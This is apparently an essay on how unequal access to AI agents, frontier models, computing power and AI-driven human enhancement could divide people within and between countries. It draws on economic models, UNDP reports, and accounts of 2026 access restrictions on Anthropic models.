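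In Liang and Xu's experiment, how patient each agent was told to be had the largest influence on who gained, and changing that instruction costs nothing. But in Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference, so it's unclear how far good instructions can make up for a weaker model. If they can, some of the advantage would go to people who know how to write them, and they may not be the richest.

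*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that poorly equipped agents tend to lose, but leaves open whether this would be worse than existing inequality, such as facing an opponent with a better lawyer. It mentions certifying agents as one remedy, so that each deals only with others of similar ability. This would help a tenant with a weaker agent only if the landlord had to take part.

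### How companies ration access

The most familiar way to ration AI is by price. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists one of its most capable models at $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes, with a faster version at twice the price. Running more agents also costs more, since ten agents doing similar work use about ten times as many tokens as one.

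When computing power runs short, companies can also cap how much each customer uses. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that when the model Claude Fable 5 returned in July 2026, subscribers on most plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on it for one week, then had to buy credits to keep using it. Anthropic didn't say whether it set these limits because chips were scarce or for commercial reasons. A shortage would probably favour large customers, who can reserve capacity in advance.

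A developer can also keep a model for its own staff. Every model spends some time inside the company before release, when outsiders can't buy it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the company, government bodies and private testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. If a company used its best model only for its own research, outsiders would find it hard to judge how far ahead the company was.

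Companies and governments also restrict access to models because people could misuse them to cause harm. In 2026, such restrictions limited who could use some of the most capable models.

### Mythos, Fable and the US government

Anthropic strictly limited access to Claude Mythos Preview from early April 2026, as *Behold Mythos!* recounts. The company gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, which uses such models to find and repair weaknesses in important software. The ability to find weaknesses would also help attackers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in Windows. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. OpenAI also gives unrestricted use of its models with strong hacking abilities only to vetted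 researchers and partners.

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs officials to design a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers would give the federal government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and the government would help choose those partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing. It also asks agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, so it doesn't reserve them for large institutions. The arrangement would still give the government access first, chosen organisations next and the public last.

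A week later, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block risky requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it shut both versions off for everyone. It said this affected hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

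The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic has an interest in the matter, though it adds that government testers agreed the safeguards were extremely strong. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless programming requests and passes them to an older model, which makes the service somewhat worse for ordinary users.

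Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) gives their number as about 100. The public got Fable 5 back on July 1. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Alignment in Lutnick's sense is about whose interests a model serves, a choice that intent alignment leaves to the model's operator.

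The rules for later models are still unclear. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that the public still didn't know which models it covered or whether it barred companies from sharing them with foreign governments. People who get access last can hardly object to the rules without seeing them.

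Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the division between Fable and Mythos continued with new versions in September. In late November, Fable 5.2 was on general sale, while Mythos 5.2 was open only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. The two share an underlying model and differ mainly where Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 74.6%.

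The tiers of 2026 were therefore narrow. A landlord and a tenant could both have used Fable, and neither would have gained much from Mythos. The restrictions were mostly based on profession and, for less than three weeks, nationality. But the shutdown in June showed how quickly users can lose a model they depend on. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few alternatives to rely most heavily on agents, so an interruption would hurt them most. Once people have copied an open-weight model, nobody can switch it off in this way, though running it still takes hardware and skill.

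### Whether a short lead would grow

A single head start matters little if everyone else soon catches up completely, but repeated head starts are more worrying because their effects compound. As an illustration with invented growth rates, suppose two equally large firms each grow 3% a month with the newest model and 1% a month with the one before it. If one firm gets a new model three months early, it ends up 6% larger than the other, and the gap stays at 6% once both have the model. If a new model comes out every six months and the same firm always gets it three months early, that firm will be 3.2 times as large as the other after ten years.

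One advantage can also help produce another. Sharp and colleagues describe a loop in which a large firm's private data improve its agents, better agents attract more customers, and those customers supply more data. Such a firm could also run more agents on its own research. For individuals, they point to the Matthew effect, the tendency of early advantages to build on themselves. If a family's agents manage its professional contacts and its children's education, the children could get better jobs, and presumably better agents of their own.

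The effects of early access depend on what people use it for as well as how long it lasts. A bank that uses Mythos to repair its software also protects customers who never had Mythos. But if a drug company uses early access to design a useful protein a few months before its rivals, it can patent the protein and stop them from using it for years.

Sharp and colleagues also describe how agents could narrow gaps. Rich people already have lawyers, accountants and assistants. Cheap agents could give everyone else some of the same help by comparing prices, spotting deceptive offers, filling in forms and claiming benefits that people didn't know about. New firms could use agents to do work that used to require a large staff. Agents may also take less skill to use over time, as people become able to instruct them in ordinary language. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* adds that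 agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users.

Lower prices could make access more equal, and in June Anthropic offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at less than half the price of Mythos Preview. If improvements in the best models also start to matter less for everyday tasks, a basic agent may be good enough for most of them. Liang and Xu's results give this some support. Their weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, their middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. A user with a model from the middle group could therefore avoid nearly all of these deals without paying for the best model.

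How far cheap agents would equalise people depends on the task. A tenant whose agent claims a housing benefit gets the whole benefit, however good the landlord's agent is. In a rent negotiation, a lawsuit or a competition for a school place, the result depends on how the competing sides compare, so giving everyone a better agent could leave their relative positions unchanged. Sharp and colleagues expect a similar pattern overall, with wide access to basic systems but continuing inequality in the most valuable uses. That seems the most likely outcome as long as the best agents cost more, because people will pay most for better agents in contests where a small advantage decides who wins.

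### Who gets superintelligent advice

Superintelligence would make these differences matter more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the usual pace, the 30 days of early access in the American order would equal about ten months of ordinary progress.

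*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some decisions will come before there is an aligned superintelligence to ask. It therefore rejects the view, held by many people who expect superintelligence, that humanity will either fail to align it and lose control for good, or succeed and then use it to solve every other problem. The paper treats takeover by whichever people control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI. To reduce the danger of takeover by people, it recommends keeping access to frontier AI open to many parties. It also discusses changing who has access to superintelligent help as a way to prepare for later challenges.

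Better advice could bring much more than a lower rent. A company or government with a superintelligent adviser might predict how its opponents would react, or draft a law whose effects nobody else could work out. Legislators who had only human experts might approve such a law without understanding it, much as people in Project Deal rated their worse deals as fair. Everyone could still vote, but voting would give them less leverage if their representatives couldn't tell what they were agreeing to.

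Equal access would not fully solve this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that human brains and institutional timetables will slow decisions even when people have excellent advice. A small group that can act within a day would therefore gain more from the same adviser than a parliament that needs months. The paper also argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. Once one group has much better advice than everyone else, it has less reason to sign such an agreement and would be in a stronger position to negotiate the terms.

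## The view that the main divide would run between countries

Some writers think divisions between countries will matter more than divisions within them. The American order of June 2026 would have cut off a German tenant's agent and left an American landlord's running, if Anthropic had been able to tell the two apart. Anton Leicht's essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery* (Asterisk, 2026) argues that the Americans who worry about a permanent underclass are among the people with least to fear. Whole countries could end up in the position these Americans fear for themselves.

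### Why Americans have protection that others lack

Leicht accepts the premises behind the underclass worry: AI keeps improving, perhaps faster than now, American developers collect most of the gains, and power goes to whoever can put the best AI to use. But he thinks ordinary Americans have some protection against falling into the bottom tier. They elect a government that could tax the AI companies, take them over, forbid some kinds of automation or shut development down. The companies know this, so they have a reason to support compensation before voters turn on them. AI profits would also enlarge the American tax base, giving the government money to share out. And economists still disagree about whether AI will replace labour or only rearrange it.

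Suppose an American company's AI replaces a call-centre worker in Ohio and another in Manila. The company pays most of its taxes in the United States, and the Ohio worker helps elect the people who set those taxes. The Manila worker can vote only for a government that can't tax the company's American profits or decide whom it supplies. The Philippines could ban the AI service, but the call centre's customers are abroad and would still buy it.

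Leicht doesn't claim the American protection is certain. If states stop needing their people, as Rudolf and Drago fear, American votes may lose their power too. But Americans would probably have some years to use them first.

Leicht counts 193 countries with no frontier developer to tax or regulate, presumably all but the United States and China. He expects AI to harm these countries without any guarantee that they will benefit. The harms cross borders easily, since criminals anywhere can use AI and a factory that uses it well can undercut exporters in countries that don't. The benefits depend on access, and Leicht sees three reasons for American companies and officials to serve Americans first: rivals can train cheaper copies on a model's answers, foreigners might misuse the model, and computing power may run short. The restrictions of 2026 were an early example of putting Americans first.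 He also thinks a lead of a few months will matter a lot, partly because staying close behind is getting more expensive, and partly because a system used for hacking or financial trading isn't good enough if a rival has a better one.

In Leicht's view, alignment solves none of this and might make it worse. A well-aligned AI would be more useful to the companies and government that run it, so American products would undercut foreign ones sooner and American power would grow faster. But Leicht mostly means that other countries would fall further behind the leaders, not get poorer. He expects countries on the periphery to keep growing at roughly the pace of the industrial age. If two economies start out equal and one grows 2% a year while the other grows 10%, the slower one will be 49% larger after 20 years, but its share of their combined output will have fallen from half to 18%. Its people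 would live better than they do now but have very little say over what the faster country did.

### Where the computing power is

The distribution of computing power supports the premise that a few countries will have the most advanced AI. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data and reports by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. Per person, the United States has added roughly 75 times as much as those countries combined.

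*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The US holds over 70% of the world's AI computing power and is pulling further ahead of China") reports that the American share is rising and reached 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models. Epoch AI can estimate these shares from customs records because almost all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total computing power by the end of 2025.

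China is also behind in large data centres. In *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, the journalist Liang (2026) counts three Chinese sites among the top 60. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Germany, Japan and France used to be strong in supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that by May 2025 they had only a marginal role in AI computing.

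Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. These companies also run data centres abroad, so a country can host a large one and have little control over what it does. Leicht's argument depends more on where the chips are and who owns them than on who uses them. A firm in Lagos can rent computing power in Virginia, but Nigeria can't tax the data centre, or keep it running if the US government objects.

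### Self-sufficiency and its price

A government that fears losing access might try to build its own AI. Leicht thinks this is the most likely way for a middle power (a country with an advanced economy but no frontier developer) to end up on the periphery for good.

He describes how one protective measure would lead to the next. In an open market, few firms would choose the domestic model, because the leaders have more talent, money, chips and user data, and their current models help to build better ones. So the government makes its own offices buy the domestic model and later presses private firms to do the same, which leaves them with a worse tool than their foreign rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that design and office work make up 20% of a machine maker's costs. If frontier AI halves those costs for a foreign rival, the rival's total costs fall from 100 to 90. If the domestic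 model cuts them by only a fifth, the home firm's total falls to 96, and its machines cost almost 7% more to make than the rival's. The government then has to protect the machine maker as well, which raises costs for every firm that buys machines. Meanwhile, technology abroad keeps improving, so opening up again gets more painful each year.

Leicht points to Latin American countries whose attempts at economic isolation in the 1970s soon failed. Protection worked better in South Korea and Taiwan, but they always planned to return to world markets, and they were growing faster than their competitors. An ageing European country that shut out frontier AI would be growing more slowly than its competitors.

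*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) draws a more encouraging lesson from South Korea. Half a century ago, advisers told the country to concentrate on growing rice, which it did best at the time. It ignored them and used industrial policy to build up manufacturing, because nobody had ever got rich by growing rice. This is a good reply to the claim that a country should never enter an industry in which it starts out behind. But South Korea got rich by exporting, which forced its firms to compete abroad, so its example supports backing a new industry more than sheltering one indefinitely.

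National capacity makes more sense as insurance. A hospital that depends on an American model can lose it overnight, as Fable's users found in June, and a weaker domestic model could keep the hospital running. The government wouldn't have to keep the American model out, so it need not start the spread of protectionism that Leicht describes. But hardly anyone would pay for the reserve model in normal times, so taxpayers would have to fund it. A government that owned an expensive system with few users would also be tempted to make people use it.

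Several countries could share the cost of AI infrastructure. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) favours this, and its report *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) suggests a common cloud for AI research in Southeast Asia and shared language models for South Asia. Pooling would also help countries bargain with large technology companies. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) treat infrastructure as a question for democracies in general, and they think democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

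Leicht would rather have countries trade for access. American developers need sites, electricity and local people who will tolerate data centres, and a country could offer these in return for a guaranteed right to use the AI they run. He thinks the United States would find it hard to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. He may be too optimistic, because the June order excluded people by nationality. A similar order could shut out users in the host country while the data centre went on serving Americans over the internet. The host could then cut off the electricity, but that would be a drastic step against an ally. Hosting also carries a security risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may see data centres as a way to hurt a rival.

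Leicht also advises countries to occupy bottlenecks, meaning parts of the economy that stay scarce as AI improves. His examples include Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory chips, German and Japanese manufacturing skill, Indian biotech production, and tourism. Taiwan's bottleneck is unusually strong because a single company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

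Most bottlenecks give a government less control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 positions and examines which ones 47 countries and territories hold. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but only one is on Swiss soil. Vietnam has four on its territory, including the assembly and testing of chips, while Vietnamese companies are linked to only one. If Vietnam threatened to withhold the output of its chip plants, it would mostly be threatening foreign owners, who could build their next plant elsewhere.

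### Catching up through cheap labour

Leicht focuses on middle powers because poorer countries have fewer strategic assets to misuse. Korinek and Stiglitz give a more severe warning about poorer countries, which could become worse off in absolute terms as well as fall behind.

Over the past fifty years, by far the most successful way for a country to escape poverty has been to use plentiful cheap labour to make simple goods, such as clothes, for export. The factories brought jobs, foreign currency, tax revenue and experience of modern production, and the country then moved on to more complex goods. Much of East Asia greatly narrowed its gap with the rich countries this way. It worked because foreign buyers needed a lot of labour and could get it more cheaply in poor countries than at home.

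Korinek and Stiglitz show what could happen when buyers need less labour. They use the production function from the ownership argument, in the case where the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1:

Y = K^a L^(1−a)

Here K and L are the capital and unskilled labour of the whole world, and skilled labour counts as capital. The poor country owns only unskilled labour, which it sells in the form of simple goods. Each worker earns (1 − a)Y/L. Since a is capital's share of income, the model represents automation as a rise in a, with machines taking over some of the tasks that workers used to do. World output goes up, which raises the wage, but labour gets a smaller share of it, which lowers the wage. For a small rise in a, the wage moves in the same direction as

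(1 − a) ln(K/L) − 1

The wage therefore falls if K/L is below e^(1/(1−a)), which is about 4.2 when a = 0.3. Firms adopt the new technology only if K/L is above 1. The table shows what happens when a rises from 0.3 to 0.4 and L stays at 1.

| | World output | Wage | Income of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2, before | 1.23 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| K = 2, after | 1.32 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| K = 10, before | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
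| K = 10, after | 2.51 | 1.51 | 1.00 |

When K is 2, the world gets 7% richer and the poor country gets 8% poorer. A country that owned some capital would lose less, and one with about 0.88 units per worker, a little under half the world average, would break even. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz think China may be among the winners, while a country that mainly exports clothes may not. When K is 10, capital is so plentiful that the wage rises and every country gains. The model doesn't show which case is closer to the real world.

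The poor country might also recover with time. Higher returns encourage people to build more capital, and in this simple model that eventually leaves workers better off than before. But if something else is scarce, such as land or minerals, its owners may take the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if machines could fully replace workers, all the long-run gains from higher productivity would go to the owners of natural resources. A country that exports copper might then do well while one that exports clothing did not, unless AI also helped industry use less copper.

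A government can tax the winners from automation to compensate the losers if both live in the same country. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries, so a whole nation could lose and nobody would be obliged to compensate it. Industrial workers in rich countries gained unions, labour laws and political power while employers needed them. AI could also weaken the bargaining power of workers in poor countries before they have made the same gains.

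Korinek and Stiglitz stressed in 2021 how uncertain all of this was. They suggested that poor countries could export services instead, such as call centre work and labelling images for AI systems, but warned that work that is easy to outsource may also be easy to automate.

### Unequal starting points in Asia and the Pacific

UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, the December 2025 report behind the article on regional computing, covers a region with over 55% of the world's people. Within that region, average income in Singapore is nearly 200 times that in Afghanistan. The report's title refers to the nineteenth century, when the industrial countries pulled away from the rest.

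According to UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), AI could add about 2 percentage points a year to the region's growth and raise productivity by up to 5% in sectors such as health and finance. The ASEAN countries of Southeast Asia could gain nearly $1 trillion in output over a decade. The worry is who gets these gains. Two extra points of growth a year would make an economy about 22% larger after ten years than without them. If Singapore got this extra growth and Afghanistan didn't, and the two otherwise grew equally fast, the gap between them would widen from 200 times to about 244 times.

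Schellekens (2025), UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, separates a capability gap from a vulnerability gap in *The Next Great Divergence*. The capability gap concerns who can use AI well. China has nearly 70% of the world's AI patents, but about a quarter of the region's people are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. The vulnerability gap concerns who gets hurt. Rich countries can pay to retrain people, but Schellekens fears that Vietnam and the Philippines would face job losses without the money to soften them. In one sample, 4.7% of women's jobs were highly exposed to automation, compared with 2.4% of men's.

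Some of this evidence comes from outside the region. UNDP's article says that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 5% in the occupations most exposed to AI, but Schellekens notes that the underlying results rely on American data. They may not apply well to India, where UNDP says 88% of jobs are informal, without formal contracts and protections.

A country that gets a new technology may still not catch up with richer ones. Schellekens cites the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who distinguish how late a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there use it. Past technologies eventually reached poor countries, but people used them less than in rich countries, and incomes still diverged. A country where many people ask a chatbot for advice could fall behind in the same way if firms elsewhere use AI in every part of their work.

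### From exploited to unneeded

In *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (March 2026), Lechuga López and Lara argue that many people in poor countries could lose their place in the economy before machines can do their jobs. They call a person economically invisible if the systems that decide on credit, insurance and contracts can't reliably observe or check that person's work. As AI takes over more of these decisions, they expect it to favour people whose lives produce clear records.

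Suppose a woman who sells cooked food for cash from a stall in Jakarta applies for a loan. A loan officer walking past could see the queue, but an AI system that works from bank records has no record of her sales and rejects her. Her food is as good as ever and no robot has replaced her, but without the loan she can't expand into the kind of business that keeps accounts, so the system rejects her again the following year.

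Lechuga López and Lara describe three possible futures for the Global South, their term for regions in a weak position in the world economy. In the best one, people in remote places get the same medical, educational and expert help as people in rich cities. In the worst, an automated economy no longer needs most people. Colonial rulers exploited the people they ruled but depended on their labour, so a plantation owner lost something when workers went on strike or ran away. Machines would remove that dependence, and poor regions would matter mainly for their land and minerals, which others could use with hardly any local workers. The third future, which they think is the most plausible, looks like the present but more unequal, with informal workers slowly losing access to the systems that provide credit and contracts.

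The paper proposes a hypothesis but doesn't test it, and at least one case in UNDP's report suggests the opposite. In Mongolia, AI credit scoring has helped nearly 4,000 businesses borrow more than $70 million in total, or about $17,500 each. Software that can assess a small firm from unusual data might pick up information that a bank would miss. But it isn't clear how many of these firms had been unable to borrow before.

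Lechuga López and Lara also doubt that everyone in a country would fare the same. Rich people in poor countries have capital and foreign connections, and would probably stay part of the AI economy while their neighbours dropped out. The owner of a Jakarta property company could then have more in common with a landlord in Ohio than with a Jakarta food vendor.

### What could reach poorer countries anyway

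Poor countries don't need frontier AI for much of what they lack. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, gets results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to more careful selection of its training data. Smaller models need less hardware, so they suit places with few chips. Reading a chest X-ray also isn't competitive, so a clinic with a cheap but accurate system is no worse off when a hospital in Boston has a better one.

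Some benefits would also arrive through trade. Leicht concedes that progress at the centre would eventually reach the periphery. A drug that AI helps discover in California can cure people in Peru once somebody sells it there at a price they can afford. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that poor countries could have shorter patents at little cost to inventors, who earn most of their money in rich countries.

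Poor countries can sometimes skip a stage of development, which economists call leapfrogging. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of building wireless networks without first laying cables. They think AI could help countries leapfrog in a similar way by giving farmers advice suited to their soil and weather, and by improving health care and teaching where experts are scarce. UNDP reports that Bhutan is trying out AI tutors in schools, that digital tools reach about 39 million farmers in Vietnam, and that flood forecasts in northeast India have become twice as accurate. The improvement in flood forecasts is the best evidence of the three because it is a measured result. The Vietnamese figure shows how many farmers the tools reach, but not whether those farmers grow or earn more.

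UNDP warns against repeating One Laptop per Child, which delivered computers to schools without enough trained teachers, local material or reliable internet, so many of the computers went unused. For the poorest places, it recommends AI that works offline on basic phones. Such AI could be enough to help a nurse decide which patients to send to a hospital, but the hospital would still need doctors and medicine.

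Korinek and Stiglitz add that health care and schooling for a country's own people bring in little foreign currency. A country could have better clinics and schools and still struggle to pay for imported food after its clothing exports collapsed. They suggest that foreign patients and retirees might bring in some of the lost currency if the country has a warm climate and good enough hospitals.

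## The view that AI-driven enhancement would divide people in body and mind

Biological differences between people could be harder to overcome than the other divisions, which people can in principle cross by inheriting shares, getting a better AI agent or emigrating. Human enhancement means using technology, such as gene editing, drugs or brain implants, to give people abilities or lifespans beyond those of ordinary good health. When people began to argue in the 1990s about whether enhancement would produce two classes of human, they mostly had genetics in mind. They brought AI into the argument later, mainly as a reason to expect enhancement sooner.

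### From GenRich to *Homo Deus*

In *Life in the Universe*, the physicist Stephen Hawking (1996) predicted that countries would pass laws against genetically engineering humans, but that some people would be unable to resist better memory, better health and longer life. He wrote that unimproved humans would be unable to compete with them, and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant".

The biologist Lee Silver imagined a genetic class system. Prospect's *Two tiers for the future* describes the United States 300 years from now, where 10% of the population, the GenRich, carry synthetic genes and everyone else is a Natural. The GenRich run the economy and the media. Naturals do low-paid work, and their schools teach only what those jobs require. In the 22nd and 23rd centuries, some Natural families can still buy their children into the upper class, but the genetic distance grows until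 hardly anyone can. GenRich parents press their children not to marry Naturals. Sociologists then find that 90% of the few mixed couples are infertile, and the classes are becoming separate species.

In *Transhumanism*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) was more worried about rights. He argued that equal rights rest on a belief that all people share an essence that matters more than differences in looks or intelligence. People who altered that essence might claim more rights than those they left behind, and the poorest countries would probably not get the technology. Buchanan, Brock and colleagues (2000), in *Genes, Justice, and Human Nature*, had earlier treated genetics as a problem of fair distribution, asking, for example, whether a right to health care covers enhancement and whether rich countries must share genetic medicine with poor ones.

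The historian Yuval Noah Harari connected enhancement to AI in *Homo Deus* (2016). He argued that once machines had replaced workers and soldiers, an elite could upgrade itself and see little point in paying for anyone else's treatment. Rudolf and Drago later made the same argument about states in general.

Xenopoulos, in *When Paths Diverge*, combined Piketty's account of wealth with the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that, from about 2045, AI will improve itself so fast that people will have to enhance their own intelligence to follow what is happening. Xenopoulos feared that only the rich would be able to enhance themselves. Amodei suggested in 2024 that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and might double the human lifespan.

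Writers often conflate three claims: that the rich would add a bodily advantage to the advantages they already have, that enhanced and unenhanced people would stop having children together and become biologically distinct, and that the enhanced would stop treating everyone else as equals. Kornienko (2025), in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, makes a similar distinction and thinks only the first claim is realistic.

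### What exists today

Almost all of this is still conjecture. In China in 2018, the scientist He Jiankui produced the first babies with edited DNA, and critics condemned the risk, the poor consent and the lack of oversight, as *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019) recounts. Kornienko describes a worldwide ban on editing that children could inherit. The main editing tool, CRISPR, is not yet safe or reliable enough to use on an embryo that will become a person, and may not be for many years.

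A genetic edit reaches every cell only if doctors make it in a very early embryo, which requires in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Gene therapy on someone already born changes only some cells. Parents who use IVF can already choose among their embryos by genetic tests, but they can choose only from the combinations their own genes produce. Intelligence would be difficult to raise by editing or choosing embryos because it depends on many genes and on a person's surroundings. Brain implants let some paralysed people control a computer, but no known implant makes a healthy person more intelligent. Nobody has shown that any treatment greatly extends human life.

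AI could speed up enhancement research, but children with edited genes would probably still take years to grow up. If AI brought a century of technological progress within ten years, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts, a child edited as an embryo in the first year would be about nine at the end. Drugs, implants and life extension for adults would therefore matter sooner than edited genes, although most of the philosophical debate is about genes.

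### Whether the rich would gain a lasting advantage

An enhancement would give the rich an added advantage only if it worked well enough to affect who gets ahead and cost more than most people could pay. The advantage would also have to last, either because children inherit it or because rich families can keep buying it.

The size of the gap would depend on how fast the technology improved and how long other people had to wait for it. Suppose the Halls can buy the newest embryo enhancement, and the Riveras have to wait ten years until they can afford the same version. If each year's version adds one point on a test of ability, a Hall baby and a Rivera baby born in the same year will be 10 points apart. If AI raises the improvement to ten points a year, the gap grows to 100 points, unless the wait also shrinks from ten years to one. So faster research widens the gap only if price cuts, safety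 trials and clinics don't speed up as much. If the technology reaches a ceiling, there will be no gap between babies born more than ten years later.

The example also shows why an early lead might not last. At one point a year, a Rivera child would be 10 points ahead of the first Hall child, born twenty years earlier. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, calls this an "enhanced rat race", in which each generation risks losing out to the next. Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's Child*, adds that the discussion presupposes rapid progress, because enhancement by gene editing is far beyond current technology. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* calls rapid progress speculation, but notes that Sparrow doesn't claim it is likely.

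If later versions do overtake earlier ones, Silver's hereditary aristocracy looks less secure. Naturals in that story can't catch up because the GenRich have inherited generations of improvements. But a clinic that could write the newest genes into any embryo might give a Natural baby the whole set at once. Only the price would keep the family out, so the split would be by ownership. Implants would also divide people by ownership, since a child doesn't inherit a parent's implant but may inherit the money to buy a better one. If money could buy life extension, that would help owners too, because a fortune could grow for longer before heirs divided it.

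Kornienko accepts that unequal access is a problem but doubts it would be catastrophic. Most technologies start out expensive and get cheaper, and many European health systems already provide costly treatments to the people who most need them. Inequality also shortens lives without gene editing. Kornienko puts the difference in life expectancy between the richest and poorest 1% of Americans at about 12 years. Uptake would probably be slow and easy to see, since edited children need clinics, willing parents and about twenty years to grow up. Governments would have time to respond. They would have less time if a drug or implant worked on adults within weeks.

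*Return of the GenRich?* (Shanks, 2009) quotes the journalist Andrew Leonard, whose simpler remedy was to tax the rich heavily and spend the money on everyone else's health care. That would work only while voters could still make the rich pay. *Inequality and Human Genetics* (Richard Hayes, 2008) objects to universal access itself, because it would start a "techno-eugenic rat race" that only authoritarian control could restrain. As with AI agents, this is a fair worry where people compete, but it is much weaker for something like resistance to malaria.

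### Whether the groups would become separate species

Splitting humanity into separate species would require far more genetic change. Kornienko notes that any two people differ at about 3 million places in their DNA, or one in every 1,000. A modern human and a Neanderthal differ at about three in every 1,000. Kornienko sets the threshold for a new species at two in 1,000, or some 6 million differences, and thinks parents are very unlikely to order that many changes. Even 6 million might not be enough, because humans and Neanderthals had children together, and most people alive today outside Africa carry some Neanderthal DNA.

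Reproductive isolation, where something stops two groups from having children together, probably matters more than the number of differences between them. Isolation usually has to last a very long time to produce separate species. People on different continents lived apart for many thousands of years and remained one species. But some finches in the Galápagos became isolated within two generations, because their hybrid offspring had larger beaks and did not attract local mates. Enhanced people might similarly lose interest in unenhanced partners, though Kornienko thinks only a totalitarian state could prevent the occasional mixed marriage.

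Scientists could also make the groups incompatible deliberately, for example by altering the genes that let sperm and egg recognise each other. Few parents would choose this, since it would give the child no benefit and rule out most possible partners. For Silver's story to come true, such an incompatibility would have to arise by accident, and in much the same form across a whole class. But some parents would want a musician and others an athlete, so they would change their children's genes in different ways. Leonard joked that the rich might redesign themselves in so many different ways that they could no longer breed with each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, expects a continuum of more and less modified people that overlaps with the unmodified.

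Space travel is a more plausible route. Enriquez argues in *True Human Diversity is Finally Imaginable. Are We Ready?* that settlers on other planets would need redesigned bodies to survive radiation and different gravity, and that their descendants would live too far away to mix with people on Earth. That prospect is very distant, and a split doesn't require it. Aristocracies have excluded outsiders for centuries without any biological difference, and Kornienko points out that racists have treated other people as a separate subspecies without any genetic basis.

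### Whether the enhanced would treat others as equals

Bostrom quotes a warning by George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi that a posthuman species would probably see ordinary humans as "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans might attack first. Bostrom replies that laws already protect people of very unequal ability from one another. For example, the tallest 90% of the population could together enslave the shortest 10%, but they don't. Kornienko similarly argues that mathematicians and professional basketball players are far above average in some ways but have not formed supremacist movements.

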